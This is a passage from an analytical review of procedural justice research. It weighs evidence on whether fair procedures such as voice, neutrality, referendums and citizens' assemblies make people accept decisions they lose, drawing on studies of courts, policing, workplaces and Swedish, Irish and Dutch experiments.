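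The weights also vary between settings. In the students' recalled disputes, respect had a weight of 0.42, neutrality 0.24 and trust only 0.13, whereas in Chicago the measure closest to trust had the largest weight. Lind and colleagues suggest that people pay most attention to whatever they have reason to worry about. Most of the students had dealt directly with their opponent, but people who hand a decision to someone else have good reason to wonder about that person's intentions. Among the 74 students who had relied mainly on a mediator or arbitrator, the correlation between trust and perceived fairness was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the rest. Students who turn to a third party may differ from those who don't, but in the second study every student rated both kinds of procedure and the difference was in the same direction (0.31 against 0.20).

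None of this establishes that standing is what people care about. Tyler (1996), in *Understanding Why the Justice of Group Procedures Matters*, still considered it unclear why fair procedures had their documented effects. People may value fair procedures as a route to truth and just results, since a neutral, well-meaning official is more likely to find out what happened and to give people what they deserve. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, contrast this explanation with the relational model.

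*The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* reports evidence that self-interest and self-respect both matter. In its two studies, Salvadorans answered questions about their government and a procedure for seeking redress when someone violates their rights, and Americans answered questions about a recent encounter. Among the Salvadorans, trust, neutrality and standing affected perceived fairness partly through concern about what people stood to gain or lose. These elements therefore involve the same mix of motives that makes voice hard to explain.

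### Fairness as a shortcut

Lind also worked with Kees van den Bos and others on a rival explanation, fairness heuristic theory. As Cropanzano and colleagues summarise it, the theory starts from a dilemma: joining a group can help a person reach her goals and give her an identity, but she has to cede some control to an authority that might exploit or reject her. She wants to know whether she can trust that authority, but she rarely has the information to judge and doesn't have time to investigate every boss and official.

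So she uses a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and judges whether the authority is trustworthy by how fairly it treats her. She forms this judgement quickly from whatever signs of fairness are available, then uses it to interpret later events. Her first impression carries extra weight, and she may hold on to it even if it was wrong.

The two explanations overlap, because one thing people want to find out is whether the group includes them. But the explanations differ on who should care most about procedure. It should be those who care about their place in the group if people use procedure to learn their standing, and those who lack better information if people use it as a shortcut.

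Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues examined the second possibility in a 1997 article. They found that people who did not know other people's outcomes relied more on the process when they judged fairness. For example, an employee who does not know what her colleagues earn cannot judge her own pay by comparison, so she has to use something else, such as how her pay was decided. In another article that year, van den Bos and two colleagues found that information people received first influenced their judgement more than what they received later. The group-value model alone does not readily explain either result. Van den Bos and Lind later broadened the theory into uncertainty management theory, which holds that people use fairness to cope with uncertainty in general, including uncertainty unrelated to the authority.

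The shortcut may be less useful to losers of a collective decision. In Gothenburg, every student could see that the class had given its money away, so nobody needed to use the procedure to guess how others had fared. The shortcut might matter more when people know the decision but cannot judge its consequences, as with a complicated tax reform. Because first impressions carry weight, an authority that stages a convincing sham hearing early on could also benefit from it for a long time.

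### One survey of the Supreme Court, read twice

The Chicago study and those by Lind and colleagues mostly relate one perception to another. Tyler acknowledged in 1988 that such data could not rigorously establish causation. A dispute about the US Supreme Court shows how much the findings depend on the causal order that researchers assume.

The political scientist James Gibson argued in 1989 that the US Supreme Court could win acceptance for unpopular rulings, but that people's views of its procedures had little effect on whether they accepted them. Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, reanalysed his data from the 1987 General Social Survey and a follow-up interview. Respondents named the political group they disliked most and imagined that it wanted to demonstrate in their neighbourhood.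 Fourteen percent said they would probably try to stop the demonstration even if that meant breaking the law. When respondents imagined that the Court had ruled that the demonstration should go ahead, the figure was 12 percent.

Gibson's regression included both the perceived fairness of the Court's procedures and its perceived legitimacy. Tyler and Rasinski objected that fair procedures might increase acceptance by making the Court seem legitimate. Holding legitimacy constant would then hide the effect, just as comparing only equally wet roads would hide the effect of rain on accidents. They estimated each step separately. Perceived fairness had a correlation of 0.42 with legitimacy, and legitimacy had a correlation of 0.15 with acceptance. The product is about 0.06, close to the correlation of 0.05 they observed between fairness and acceptance.

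They were right about the regression, but their figures also support a good part of Gibson's conclusion. The correlation of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of about 600, and even a correlation of 0.06 would account for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in acceptance. Procedure was strongly linked with legitimacy but only very weakly with what people said they would do. The survey was a hard test of the second link, though, because so few people were prepared to break the law.

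The match between 0.06 and 0.05 also does not establish the causal order. If legitimacy came first, supporting the Court would lead people both to think its procedures fair and to accept its rulings. Fairness and acceptance would then have the same correlation, 0.42 × 0.15, but making the procedures seem fairer would not increase acceptance.

Tyler and Rasinski also argued that legitimacy depended more on procedure than on agreement with the Court's decisions, since the correlation between agreement and legitimacy was only 0.13. But the survey measured agreement only by asking whether the Court was generally too liberal, too conservative or about right. They conceded that the answers were hard to interpret.

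### What happened when police officers changed their behaviour

In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, which updates a 2017 essay, Nagin and Telep (2020) still saw a lack of evidence that fairer treatment by the police changes people's view of police legitimacy and thereby causes them to obey the law more. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* raises the same objection and adds that tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny even if they work.

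Tyler replied to the original essay in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). He argued that experiments and other causal studies from different fields gave reformers enough reason to proceed. His critics took him to agree that direct evidence from policing was scarce, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about how to present that evidence to policy makers.

Nagin and Telep say their criticism is more than a call for a randomised trial. They argue that people's ideas about the police build up over a lifetime from history, culture, community and family, so one or two respectful encounters are unlikely to change them much. They also doubt that respectful policing will reduce theft or violence, because laws against them already have lasting legitimacy. That second argument is harder to apply to a disputed tax or road, where people have not already accepted the decision. Nagin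 and Telep still favour treating people fairly for its own sake.

A randomised trial followed, which Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. Officers in some crime hot spots in several American cities received intensive training in procedural justice. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a later review, describes the comparison group as untrained officers in standard hot spots. The trained officers behaved more fairly, treated people less disrespectfully and made fewer arrests. Crime fell. Residents had a better opinion of the police on harassment and violence, but their ratings of police procedural justice and legitimacy did not differ significantly between the groups.

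So training can change an objective procedure, at least in how officers treat people. The legitimacy result makes it hard to attribute the fall in crime to the mechanism Tyler proposed. Residents' better opinions are also hard to interpret, because the trained officers arrested fewer people. Some residents may have been responding to fewer unwelcome outcomes rather than to better treatment.

Evidence from a larger set of programmes is somewhat more favourable. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review of 28 studies of police training that included at least one principle of procedural justice. The odds of reporting fair treatment were 1.47 times as high among people who dealt with police in the training programmes as in the comparison groups. The odds ratio was 1.62 for compliance and cooperation and 1.58 for legitimacy, but the legitimacy estimate came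 from only seven evaluations and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.148). The similar ratios suggest that training may well improve legitimacy, but that there were too few studies to establish this.

These programmes usually taught several things at once. In Greater Manchester, for example, officers learned to use people's names, show empathy, avoid words such as "obviously" and explain the next steps. If results improve after such a course, researchers cannot tell whether respect, trust or neutrality was responsible. To isolate one element, they have to vary it while keeping the others the same, as one team did with neutrality in school classes.

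## Which losers does a fair procedure win over, and which does it not?

An authority most needs the benefits of a fair procedure when it has bad news to deliver. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, argued that this is also when a fair procedure does the most good. They proposed that procedures and outcomes interact, so that the fairness of the procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad, and the outcome affects their reactions more when the procedure is unfair.

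### The interaction in numbers

An equation makes the claim exact:

*R* = *a* + *bO* + *cP* + *dOP*

*R* is a person's reaction, such as acceptance of a decision on a seven-point scale. *O* is 1 if the outcome is favourable and 0 if it is unfavourable, and *P* is 1 if the procedure is fair and 0 if it is unfair. A favourable outcome adds *b* to the reaction when the procedure is unfair. A fair procedure adds *c* to a loser's reaction and *c* + *d* to a winner's. The interaction claim is that *b* and *c* are positive and *d* is negative, so a fair procedure improves losers' reactions more than winners'.

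Suppose that *a* is 2, *b* is 3, *c* is 2 and *d* is −1.5. These numbers are invented, but they produce the pattern that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe:

| Invented example | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable outcome | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Favourable outcome | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between winners and losers | 3 | 1.5 | |

The fair procedure halves the gap in acceptance between winners and losers. Losers under the fair procedure (4) are still less accepting than winners under the unfair one (5).

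If *d* were zero, a fair procedure would add 2 points to everyone's reaction. Losers would still rise from 2 to 4, but winners would rise from 5 to 7, so the gap would stay at 3. A fair procedure can therefore win losers over without any interaction. Esaiasson and colleagues found no interaction in their Swedish experiments, but researchers have to look at *c*, the gain among losers, to tell whether a fair procedure won them over.

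### How well the evidence supports it

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 independent samples, about half from laboratory experiments and half from field studies. The field studies covered litigants in arbitration, employees who had survived layoffs, and 106 researchers whose papers a psychology journal had rejected or sent back for revision. Most of the samples were American, but the pattern also appeared in one German, two Hong Kong and four Dutch samples.

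Some of the experiments measured behaviour. In one by Jerald Greenberg, 102 students did a clerical task, and some received less pay than their work deserved. Greenberg varied how well founded the explanation of the pay was and how sensitively the experimenter delivered it. The students then had a chance to steal money, and they stole the most when low pay came with a poor explanation or insensitive treatment.

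The number 45 makes the pattern look more certain than it is, because the review's main table includes only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure. In a footnote, Brockner and Wiesenfeld name five studies that found no interaction and three that found the opposite one, with outcomes mattering more under fair procedures. Some researchers had never tested for an interaction. Many of the studies in the table measured several reactions and found the interaction on only some. In one study of employees disciplined by their supervisors, 5 of 18 possible interactions were significant.

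Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis because the reactions varied so much, so their review does not estimate how large *d* usually is. It does give good reason to think that *d* is often negative.

The interaction could also be an artefact of the scales. If winners already give nearly the highest rating, a fair procedure cannot raise it much. This happened in a mock trial from 1978, where winners under an unfair procedure averaged 8.83 out of 9 on one measure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reply that such high ratings were rare. Even in the mock trial, the interaction appeared on other measures where these winners averaged as low as 5.25. These lower averages answer the simplest version of the objection, but raising a rating from 5 to 6 may still be harder than raising it from 2 to 3.

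A bigger problem in applying these studies to collective decisions is that only about half a dozen measured anything close to accepting a decision. Most measured trust in managers, commitment to an employer, satisfaction or perceived fairness.

Two of those studies are especially relevant because the decision applied to a whole group. In one, Greenberg surveyed 732 clerical employees of a financial services company that had banned smoking at work. The ban was hardest on heavy smokers, and their acceptance depended more than other employees' on how thoroughly and sensitively the company had presented it. However, the measure of acceptance combined the ban's perceived fairness with commitment to the company and plans to leave it. In the other study, 20 teams of managers did a strategy exercise. When the leader's decision went against the team's preferences, members' commitment to it depended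 more on whether the leader had visibly paid attention to their views.

### Why losers look at the procedure

People tend to look for explanations when something bad or unexpected happens. A loser therefore wants to know why she lost and what it means for her, while a winner has little reason to ask how the decision was made. Brockner and Wiesenfeld use this idea to connect four more specific explanations of the interaction.

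Folger's account of resentment and the group-value model both hold that a fair procedure softens a loss. In Folger's account, it does so by justifying the outcome, and in the group-value model, by reassuring the loser of her standing in the group. A third explanation is about blame. If the judge is a friend of the opposing lawyer, a defendant who loses will probably blame the friendship for the verdict.

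The remaining explanation is long-term self-interest. People expect a procedure to outlast any single decision, so a fair one suggests that they will do better in future. A loser who expects to win her share of later decisions has less reason to mind losing this one.

Schaubroeck, May and Brown's study of a pay freeze fits this last explanation. They studied 173 salaried employees at a manufacturing plant where salaries had been frozen for a year. Half attended workshops where they learned that senior managers had considered employees' concerns and applied the freeze impartially. The employees also rated how much hardship the freeze had caused them. Greater hardship went with much lower trust in management and commitment to the company among those who had not attended, but it was unrelated to either among those who had.

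Perhaps the workshops led employees to trust that the company would make up for the freeze later. But trust is both the supposed reason losers put up with a bad outcome and one of the reactions the study measured. Employees who trust their managers might still think the freeze was wrong and want it reversed.

Expectations about the future cannot explain every case either. Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that participants in most laboratory experiments deal with the authority only once, yet the interaction between procedure and outcome appears there too.

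### When a fair procedure makes failure hurt more

The pattern reverses for people's feelings about themselves. In an experiment by Schroth and Shah, students took a test of managerial potential and learned whether a recruiter would have hired them. Some heard that the assessment was objective, consistent and accurate, and others heard the opposite. Success and failure affected the students' self-esteem much more when they thought the assessment was fair, so *d* in the equation is positive for self-esteem.

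Brockner and Wiesenfeld found this reversal in four samples. Schroth and Shah suggested that it depends on whom people hold responsible. A candidate who fails an unfair test can blame the test, but one who fails a fair test has to consider that she might not be good enough. A fair test might therefore make her think better of the company but feel worse about herself.

Losing a vote is less personal than failing a test. A resident outvoted on a new road may learn that few of her neighbours share her view, but not that she lacks ability. Still, if losing threatens people's self-image at all, they have a motive to decide that the procedure was unfair.

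### Losing more than once

Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, argued that losers' motive to see the process as biased grows stronger with each defeat. People can attribute one loss to bad luck, but those who keep losing need a better explanation, and bias provides one. If people reason this way, repeated losers will doubt even a fair procedure.

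The experimenters tested the idea in early 2019 with 2,146 people in Ireland, where voters are used to referendums. Each participant voted on three real constitutional questions: the waiting period for divorce, the voting age, and an article about a woman's place in the home. After each vote, participants were told whether a majority of several thousand other citizens had agreed with them. The experimenters assigned these results at random, so participants could win or lose regardless of how they voted, and revealed this at the end.

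On a seven-point scale, losers of the first vote were 1.79 points less willing than winners to "accept and comply with" the decision. Among people who lost the third vote, those who had already lost once were less accepting than those who had not lost before, and two earlier losses reduced acceptance about twice as much as one.

The other results compare people by how many of the three votes they lost:

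| Votes lost | Fairness of the process (1 to 7) | Frustration (0 to 1) | Change in satisfaction with democracy (scale 0 to 10) | Change in political trust (scale 0 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.82 | 0.08 | +0.47 | +0.26 |
| One | 5.62 | 0.14 | +0.61 | +0.13 |
| Two | 5.31 | 0.25 | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| Three | 5.09 | 0.32 | +0.21 | −0.41 |

Everyone voted under the same procedure, and chance decided who lost. Losing therefore caused the fall in perceived fairness from 5.82 to 5.09, which confirms that the outcome affects how people rate a process.

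The results only partly fit the theory. Kern and colleagues expected a run of losses to do disproportionate damage, but perceived fairness fell fairly steadily from the first loss. As expected, opinions of the political system changed only after three losses, and then only slightly. Three-time losers ended up 0.26 points lower on satisfaction with democracy and 0.70 points lower on political trust than people who won every time, differences of less than 3 percent of either scale. Their satisfaction with democracy still rose during the survey, but less than other people's.

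Participants who lost three times were also the only ones who never won. They might have lost trust because of the third defeat, or because they had no victory to suggest that they could win. The difference matters for a permanent minority, because if one victory is enough to keep people's trust, it might help to hold votes on questions where the usual losers have a real chance.

The votes were hypothetical and held minutes apart. Real defeats would have larger consequences, but people would also have months or years to get over them. The experimenters did not vary the procedure, so they could not test whether fair treatment stops winning over people who keep losing. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's reasoning implies that it should be less effective, since people who regularly suffer injustice come to expect bad outcomes, and an expected loss gives them less reason to look at how the authority reached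 its decision.

Research on public services is more encouraging about what happens over time. In *Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States*, De Blok and Kumlin (2022) surveyed the same people three times about their experiences with welfare institutions. Poor service reduced political trust, but less so among people who felt they had been able to voice their views. Feeling able to do so was especially important for the trust of the "losers", defined here as people dissatisfied with the quality of a service.

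De Blok and Kumlin surveyed the same people more than once, so they could separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. But other events between the surveys could have changed both a person's experiences and her trust.

The panel also measured trust in politics, so it doesn't show whether people accepted any particular decision. And a referendum doesn't give the losing side the kind of hearing that a welfare office can give someone whose claim it rejects.

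### When losers expect bias

A chance to speak does little good if the listener has already taken sides. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) argued in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* that people usually expect an authority from another group to have done so. They ran two experiments, each with 128 students at a Swedish university, in which the authority always came from a different group and had a reputation for being either biased or unbiased.

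In the first experiment, students imagined that they worked in the Blue department of a company and wanted to lead a new project. A manager from the Red department would choose between them and a Red colleague. Their Blue colleagues told them either that this manager often favoured Red employees or that the manager never did. The manager then either let both candidates argue their case or let neither do so, and announced who would lead the project.

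The second experiment was more realistic. Students took a fake psychological test, which assigned them and a supervisor to different "association styles", and then worked on a counting task. The supervisor gave a bonus prize either to the student or to a worker who shared the supervisor's style. Before deciding, the supervisor either asked for the student's opinion or said it was of no interest.

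| Average on a seven-point scale | No voice | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, unbiased reputation | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Acceptance, biased reputation | 6.44 | 6.00 |
| Intention to protest, unbiased reputation | 4.36 | 2.95 |
| Intention to protest, biased reputation | 3.83 | 3.63 |

Voice increased acceptance and reduced protest when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased, but had no reliable effect on either when the authority had a reputation for bias. In the latter case, acceptance fell from 6.44 to 6.00, but a drop that small could be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that voice backfires under a biased authority.

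The first experiment also shows that trust is a poor measure of acceptance. Students who had been able to speak respected and trusted the manager more, even when the manager had a reputation for bias. In that case, however, their better opinion of the manager did not make them more willing to go along with the decision. A survey that measured only trust would have overstated the hearing's success.

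The averages in the table combine winners and losers. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's account would predict that voice reduces protest more among losers than among winners. Ståhl and colleagues found no sign of this in the second experiment, but with only 16 students for each combination of reputation, voice and outcome, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The evidence that outcomes matter more when people expect bias was weaker. In the second experiment, winning or losing the bonus affected students' views of the fairness of the supervisor's choice only if the supervisor had a reputation for bias. Their intention to protest showed a similar pattern, but that difference could be due to chance. Still, people who expect discrimination could plausibly see a loss as proof of it.

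Ståhl and colleagues advise authorities to tell people explicitly and truthfully that they are unbiased. In both experiments, that assurance came from people on the student's own side, who were Blue colleagues in the first and earlier participants with the same association style in the second. A council probably cannot get the same effect by declaring itself unbiased. It would need a record of unbiased decisions that past losers are willing to confirm.

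### Loyalty to which group?

Procedures might matter less to outsiders because they expect bias. Under the group-value model, another reason is that people who do not identify with a group care less about their standing in it. Ståhl and colleagues review several surveys that support this prediction. Among people who identified weakly with the group an authority represented, acceptance of decisions was linked less strongly to procedural fairness and more strongly to the outcome.

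Three studies by Leung, Tong and Lind found the reverse for decisions that affected a whole group: procedure mattered less to the members who identified most strongly with it. The two sets of findings may be compatible because the outcomes differed. A loyal employee can accept a personal sacrifice and take comfort from respectful treatment when a supervisor's decision concerns only that employee, but loyalty gives members more reason to object when a decision harms the whole group.

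The word "group" can also mean two things in a collective decision. A farmer who loses a national vote on water rights belongs both to the nation that made the decision and to the farmers it hurts. If this reading of the studies is right, a fair vote could be more likely to win him over the more attached he is to the nation, while attachment to other farmers could have the opposite effect. Researchers who ask only how strongly people identify with "the group" may get opposite results depending on which group they mean.

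### When the outcome is a matter of right and wrong

The farmer may be open to compensation or hope to win next time. Either prospect is less help to someone who thinks a decision is morally wrong. People tend to believe their moral convictions apply to everyone, whatever a majority or an authority decides, so winning a later vote on another issue would not make up for losing this one.

*Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) defines a moral mandate as a strong attitude rooted in moral conviction. The psychologist Linda Skitka argued that people protect such attitudes because the attitudes are central to their identity. In her "value protection model", people judge a decision mainly by whether it agrees with their moral position, and may then judge the procedure by the decision it produced.

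Skitka (2002), in *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, tested the model with people's views on abortion, civil rights and immigration. At first, when neither the Supreme Court nor a state referendum posed an obvious threat to their position, having a moral mandate was unrelated to how fair people considered the institution. Later, when the Court or the referendum might threaten their position, the strength of the mandate predicted how fair they found the procedure and the outcome, and whether they accepted the decision, while their earlier opinion of the institution's fairness predicted none of these.

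The study's main strength is that Skitka asked people about the institutions before the threat. If she had asked only afterwards, she could not have known whether their belief that the procedure was unfair was a cause or a result of their rejecting the decision.

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen reached a similar conclusion from the case of Elián González, a young Cuban boy whose mother drowned in 1999 while they were crossing the sea to Florida. His relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, but his father wanted him back in Cuba. Federal agents seized him from the relatives' house in April 2000, and he returned to Cuba that June. Skitka and Mullen surveyed Americans before and after these events. People's moral positions on where the boy belonged predicted their later judgements of fairness better than their earlier opinions of the procedure did.

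This was a real decision that people cared about, but researchers could not vary how the government handled it. An armed raid is also an unusual test of whether fair procedures can calm opponents.

In 2008 Jaime Napier and Tyler questioned whether moral convictions override procedural fairness. Skitka and Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008). They defended their statistical methods and repeated that, among people with strong moral convictions, earlier views of the procedure had little or no effect on whether those people thought the outcome fair or accepted the decision.

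Part of the difficulty is deciding when to ask people about fairness. Answers given after a decision partly reflect its outcome, as in the Irish experiment. Asking beforehand avoids that problem but may underestimate the effect of the procedure, because someone's general opinion of the Supreme Court does not include what she later learns about how the judges handled a case she cares about. Even in the general public, Tyler and Rasinski had found almost no correlation between the Court's perceived fairness and acceptance of an unpopular ruling. A weak result among people with moral convictions is therefore only partly evidence about the effect of moral conviction.

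Skitka and Mullen also acknowledged that, even among people with strong moral preferences, views of a procedure before the outcome sometimes predicted how fair they thought it was afterward. So moral conviction does not always make people change their opinion of the process. But thinking a procedure fair does not seem to lead them to accept its result. A voter who believes that abortion is killing may agree that officials ran the referendum properly and still refuse to go along with the result.

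## How much acceptance can a fair procedure gain for a policy that binds everyone?

Moral conviction is a hard test for procedural justice theory, but a fair procedure seems to gain little acceptance even for ordinary policies, such as rules on whether teachers may take away noisy phones. Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments on policies that bind a whole group. In the typical experiment, using the procedure the researchers expected people to prefer raised acceptance by about 4 percent of the scale, while getting the outcome they wanted raised people's acceptance by about 34 percent.

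They concluded that a decent democratic government has little to gain from improving how it already makes decisions. In the main reply, two political scientists in Belgium reuse some of the same data but dispute the standard used to judge the results. Experiments in Ireland and Italy have since found larger gains.

### Five arrows

Eighteen of the 27 were vignette experiments, in which people read about an imaginary decision. The other nine took place in school classes in the Gothenburg area, which again chose between giving money to charity and keeping it. In both kinds, the experimenters asked people what they wanted, assigned a procedure at random, and measured perceived fairness and acceptance after people learned the decision.

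The chain from procedure to perceived fairness to acceptance has two links, which Esaiasson and colleagues labelled *A* and *B*. They added two arrows for the outcome, *C* and *D*, and one, *E*, for any effect of the procedure that bypasses perceived fairness. Leaving out the constants, the model is:

Fairness = *A* × procedure + *C* × outcome

Acceptance = *B* × fairness + *D* × outcome + *E* × procedure

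Fairness and acceptance run from 0 to 1. "Procedure" is 1 for the arrangement that should seem fairer and 0 for the alternative, and "outcome" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. Substituting the first equation into the second gives total effects on acceptance of *A* × *B* + *E* for the procedure and *C* × *B* + *D* for the outcome.

| Arrow | Experiment 1 | Median of 27 experiments | 1,001 Swedes |
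|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: procedure to fairness | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| *B*: fairness to acceptance | 0.378 | 0.395 | 0.467 |
| *C*: outcome to fairness | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.258 |
| *D*: outcome to acceptance | 0.323 | 0.258 | 0.295 |
| *E*: procedure to acceptance, bypassing fairness | −0.011 | 0.008 | −0.034 |
| Total effect of the procedure | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Total effect of the outcome | 0.397 | 0.344 | 0.416 |

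Each median stands alone, so the arrows in the middle column do not combine exactly into its totals.

In Experiment 1, the station experiment on banning religious symbols, the referendum raised acceptance by 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108 through perceived fairness. Arrow *E* subtracts 0.011, for a total effect of 0.097. Winning raised acceptance by 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074 through perceived fairness and by 0.323 directly, for a total effect of 0.397. On the original seven-point scale, the referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 of a point and winning raised it by about 2.4 points.

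These figures also imply a limit on what any procedure could achieve. To match the effect of winning through perceived fairness alone, a procedure would have to raise perceived fairness by 0.397 ÷ 0.378 = 1.05, slightly more than the whole scale from "completely unfair" to "completely fair".

The theory implies that *E* should be zero, because a procedure is supposed to work by seeming fair, but in several experiments *E* was clearly negative. Perhaps people disliked something about referendums that the fairness question did not measure. But a negative *E* can also result from bias in *B*. If trusting people report both more fairness and more acceptance, the estimate of *B* is too large, and so is *A* × *B*. *E* then comes out too low, because *A* × *B* and *E* must add up to the total effect. Random assignment makes the total effect reliable, so the totals are safer to rely on than the separate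 arrows.

### How much more winning matters

In the experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, the median total was 0.344 for the effect of the outcome and 0.039 for the effect of the procedure, a ratio of nearly nine. They describe the outcome's effect as consistently "about twice as strong", but the ratio was close to two in only three of the 27 experiments. In eight, people accepted the decision slightly less under the procedure that should have seemed fairer. The benefit of the procedure was statistically significant in seven of the 27 experiments, while the outcome had a clear effect in all of them.

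The two effects differ by about 0.3, or nearly two points on the seven-point scale. This difference is more informative than their ratio of nine, because dividing by a number close to zero exaggerates small differences.

The gain also depended on what the experimenters changed. Fifteen of the comparisons set a direct vote against a decision by experts or elected representatives, with a median gain of 0.071. The other twelve varied how one of these arrangements worked, for example by making the ballot secret, the public debate calmer or the turnout higher, and their median gain was only 0.015. It seldom made any difference whether experts or elected representatives decided. Esaiasson and colleagues think a referendum is probably the most effective procedure for a government that wants acceptance, but most countries can hold one only rarely.

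The count of 27 somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons come from 12 sets of data. The travellers at the station, for instance, supplied two comparisons, one of a referendum with experts and one of a referendum with politicians. Most of the other participants were teenagers.

To meet the second concern, Esaiasson and colleagues ran a further vignette experiment with a probability sample of 1,001 Swedish adults. In the vignette, either a referendum or the local council decided whether a town should ban begging, a major controversy in Sweden at the time. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123 but acceptance by only 0.024, while a favourable outcome raised acceptance by 0.416. With differently worded questions, the gains in acceptance were 0.004 for the referendum and 0.377 for a favourable outcome. The sample was large enough to make a gain from the referendum above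 about 0.06 unlikely, so noisy data alone don't explain the small estimate.

### A discussion before the decision and a vote held twice

Only three of the 27 experiments tested the qualities that procedural justice researchers usually study. Two of these, both from the 2009 experiment with 12 classes, tested voice. When the teacher decided, letting students discuss the options first raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. When the students voted, discussion had no clear effect on either. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that voting had already given these students a part in the decision, so discussion added little.

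These tests of voice are weak because each comparison has only three classes on each side. The results are compatible with no gain in acceptance, but also with a gain of about 0.1, as large as the gain from the referendum in the station experiment.

Neutrality had a larger effect. In other classes, students voted and the experimenters either let the result stand or sided with the losing option and made the class vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher when they let the result stand. This was the second-largest procedural gain in the 27 experiments and a little over half the effect of winning, which was 0.249.

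Perceived fairness explains less than half of this gain in acceptance. Leaving the vote alone raised perceived fairness by only 0.102, which accounts for 0.050 of the gain, and the remaining 0.085 is arrow *E*. Students may have resented voting twice for reasons other than unfairness, or the single broad question about fairness may have measured their feelings poorly.

The comparison is also between an ordinary vote and open favouritism, so it indicates how much acceptance an authority could lose by interfering with a vote. An authority that already respects the result cannot gain as much by becoming more neutral.

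### The same data with a different yardstick

How disappointing the Swedish results are depends on what a procedure has to achieve. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argued that researchers should compare procedures that involve citizens with the way representatives decide now, rather than with an ideal of how citizens ought to behave. One such ideal would be that losers think as well of a process as winners do.

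They analysed 12 experiments with 5,352 participants in total. Nine were Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, including the one about begging. The other three were new and used animated films about an imaginary decision in the viewer's own Dutch town. In one film, the town was considering a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees. Either the mayor and councillors decided alone, or 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the plan and the council did what most of them preferred.

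In all 12 experiments, people rated the process as fairer when citizens took part, even if they disliked the outcome. Across the results in the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, citizens taking part raised perceived fairness almost as much as winning did, with median effects of about 0.19 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two of the experiments show how this can affect losers. The table gives all ratings relative to the losers' rating under a decision by politicians, which is set at zero.

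| Perceived fairness | Politicians decide | Citizens take part |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee centre: losers | 0 | 0.09 |
| Refugee centre: winners | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Refugee centre: gap | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Begging ban: losers | 0 | 0.20 |
| Begging ban: winners | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Begging ban: gap | 0.33 | 0.19 |

In the refugee experiment, involving citizens raised winners' and losers' ratings alike by 0.09, so the gap between them stayed at 0.13. The forum did not bring the two sides closer together, but losers thought better of it than of the council.

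The begging experiment is the exception. There the referendum raised losers' ratings by 0.20 and winners' by only about 0.06, which cut the gap by more than a third. None of the other experiments produced clear evidence of a change in the gap. (The appendix prints one classroom experiment's figures a second time in place of another's, so one of the 12 remains unknown.)

Werner and Marien make a good case for comparing losers under different procedures, rather than losers with winners. A town council can choose a procedure that losers consider fairer than the current one, even though it cannot choose one that makes them feel like winners.

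Their evidence is about perceived fairness, though, not acceptance. In the begging experiment, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123 on average but acceptance by only 0.024. Losers' acceptance may have risen by more than the average, because their fairness ratings did, but Esaiasson and colleagues report acceptance only for winners and losers together.

Higher fairness ratings might still be useful if they build trust in an authority as it makes many decisions. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that possibility and limit their conclusion to whether people accept particular policies.

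### What a government can actually change

Ranking the two effects is also misleading because a government can give everyone a referendum, but whichever option it adopts will please one side and displease the other.

Suppose 55 percent of a town wants to ban religious symbols in schools and 45 percent does not. In the station experiment, winners were 0.397 more accepting than losers. Choosing the majority's option over the minority's raises the share of winners by 10 percentage points, so average acceptance rises by 0.10 × 0.397 = 0.040. Letting the town vote instead of leaving the decision to experts would raise average acceptance by 0.097, whichever side won.

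More generally, if a share *w* of the population belongs to the majority, choosing the majority's option raises average acceptance by (2*w* − 1) × 0.397. This exceeds the procedural effect of 0.097 only when the majority is larger than about 62 percent. With the smaller procedural effect from the begging experiment, the threshold falls to about 53 percent. When opinion is almost evenly divided, even a modest procedural gain can raise average acceptance more than choosing the more popular option.

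The calculation assumes that the procedure affects winners and losers equally, and it leaves out the cost of a referendum. It also concerns average acceptance, while an authority may be worried about the people who lost. In the station experiment, people who lost a referendum were still about 0.30 less accepting than people who got what they wanted from the experts.

### Losers who had a citizens' assembly on their side

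A referendum lets every voter take part. A citizens' assembly usually has between 20 and a few hundred members, chosen by lot, who hear from experts and debate an issue before recommending a policy. So few people take part that an assembly can make a policy widely acceptable only if it impresses people who were not there.

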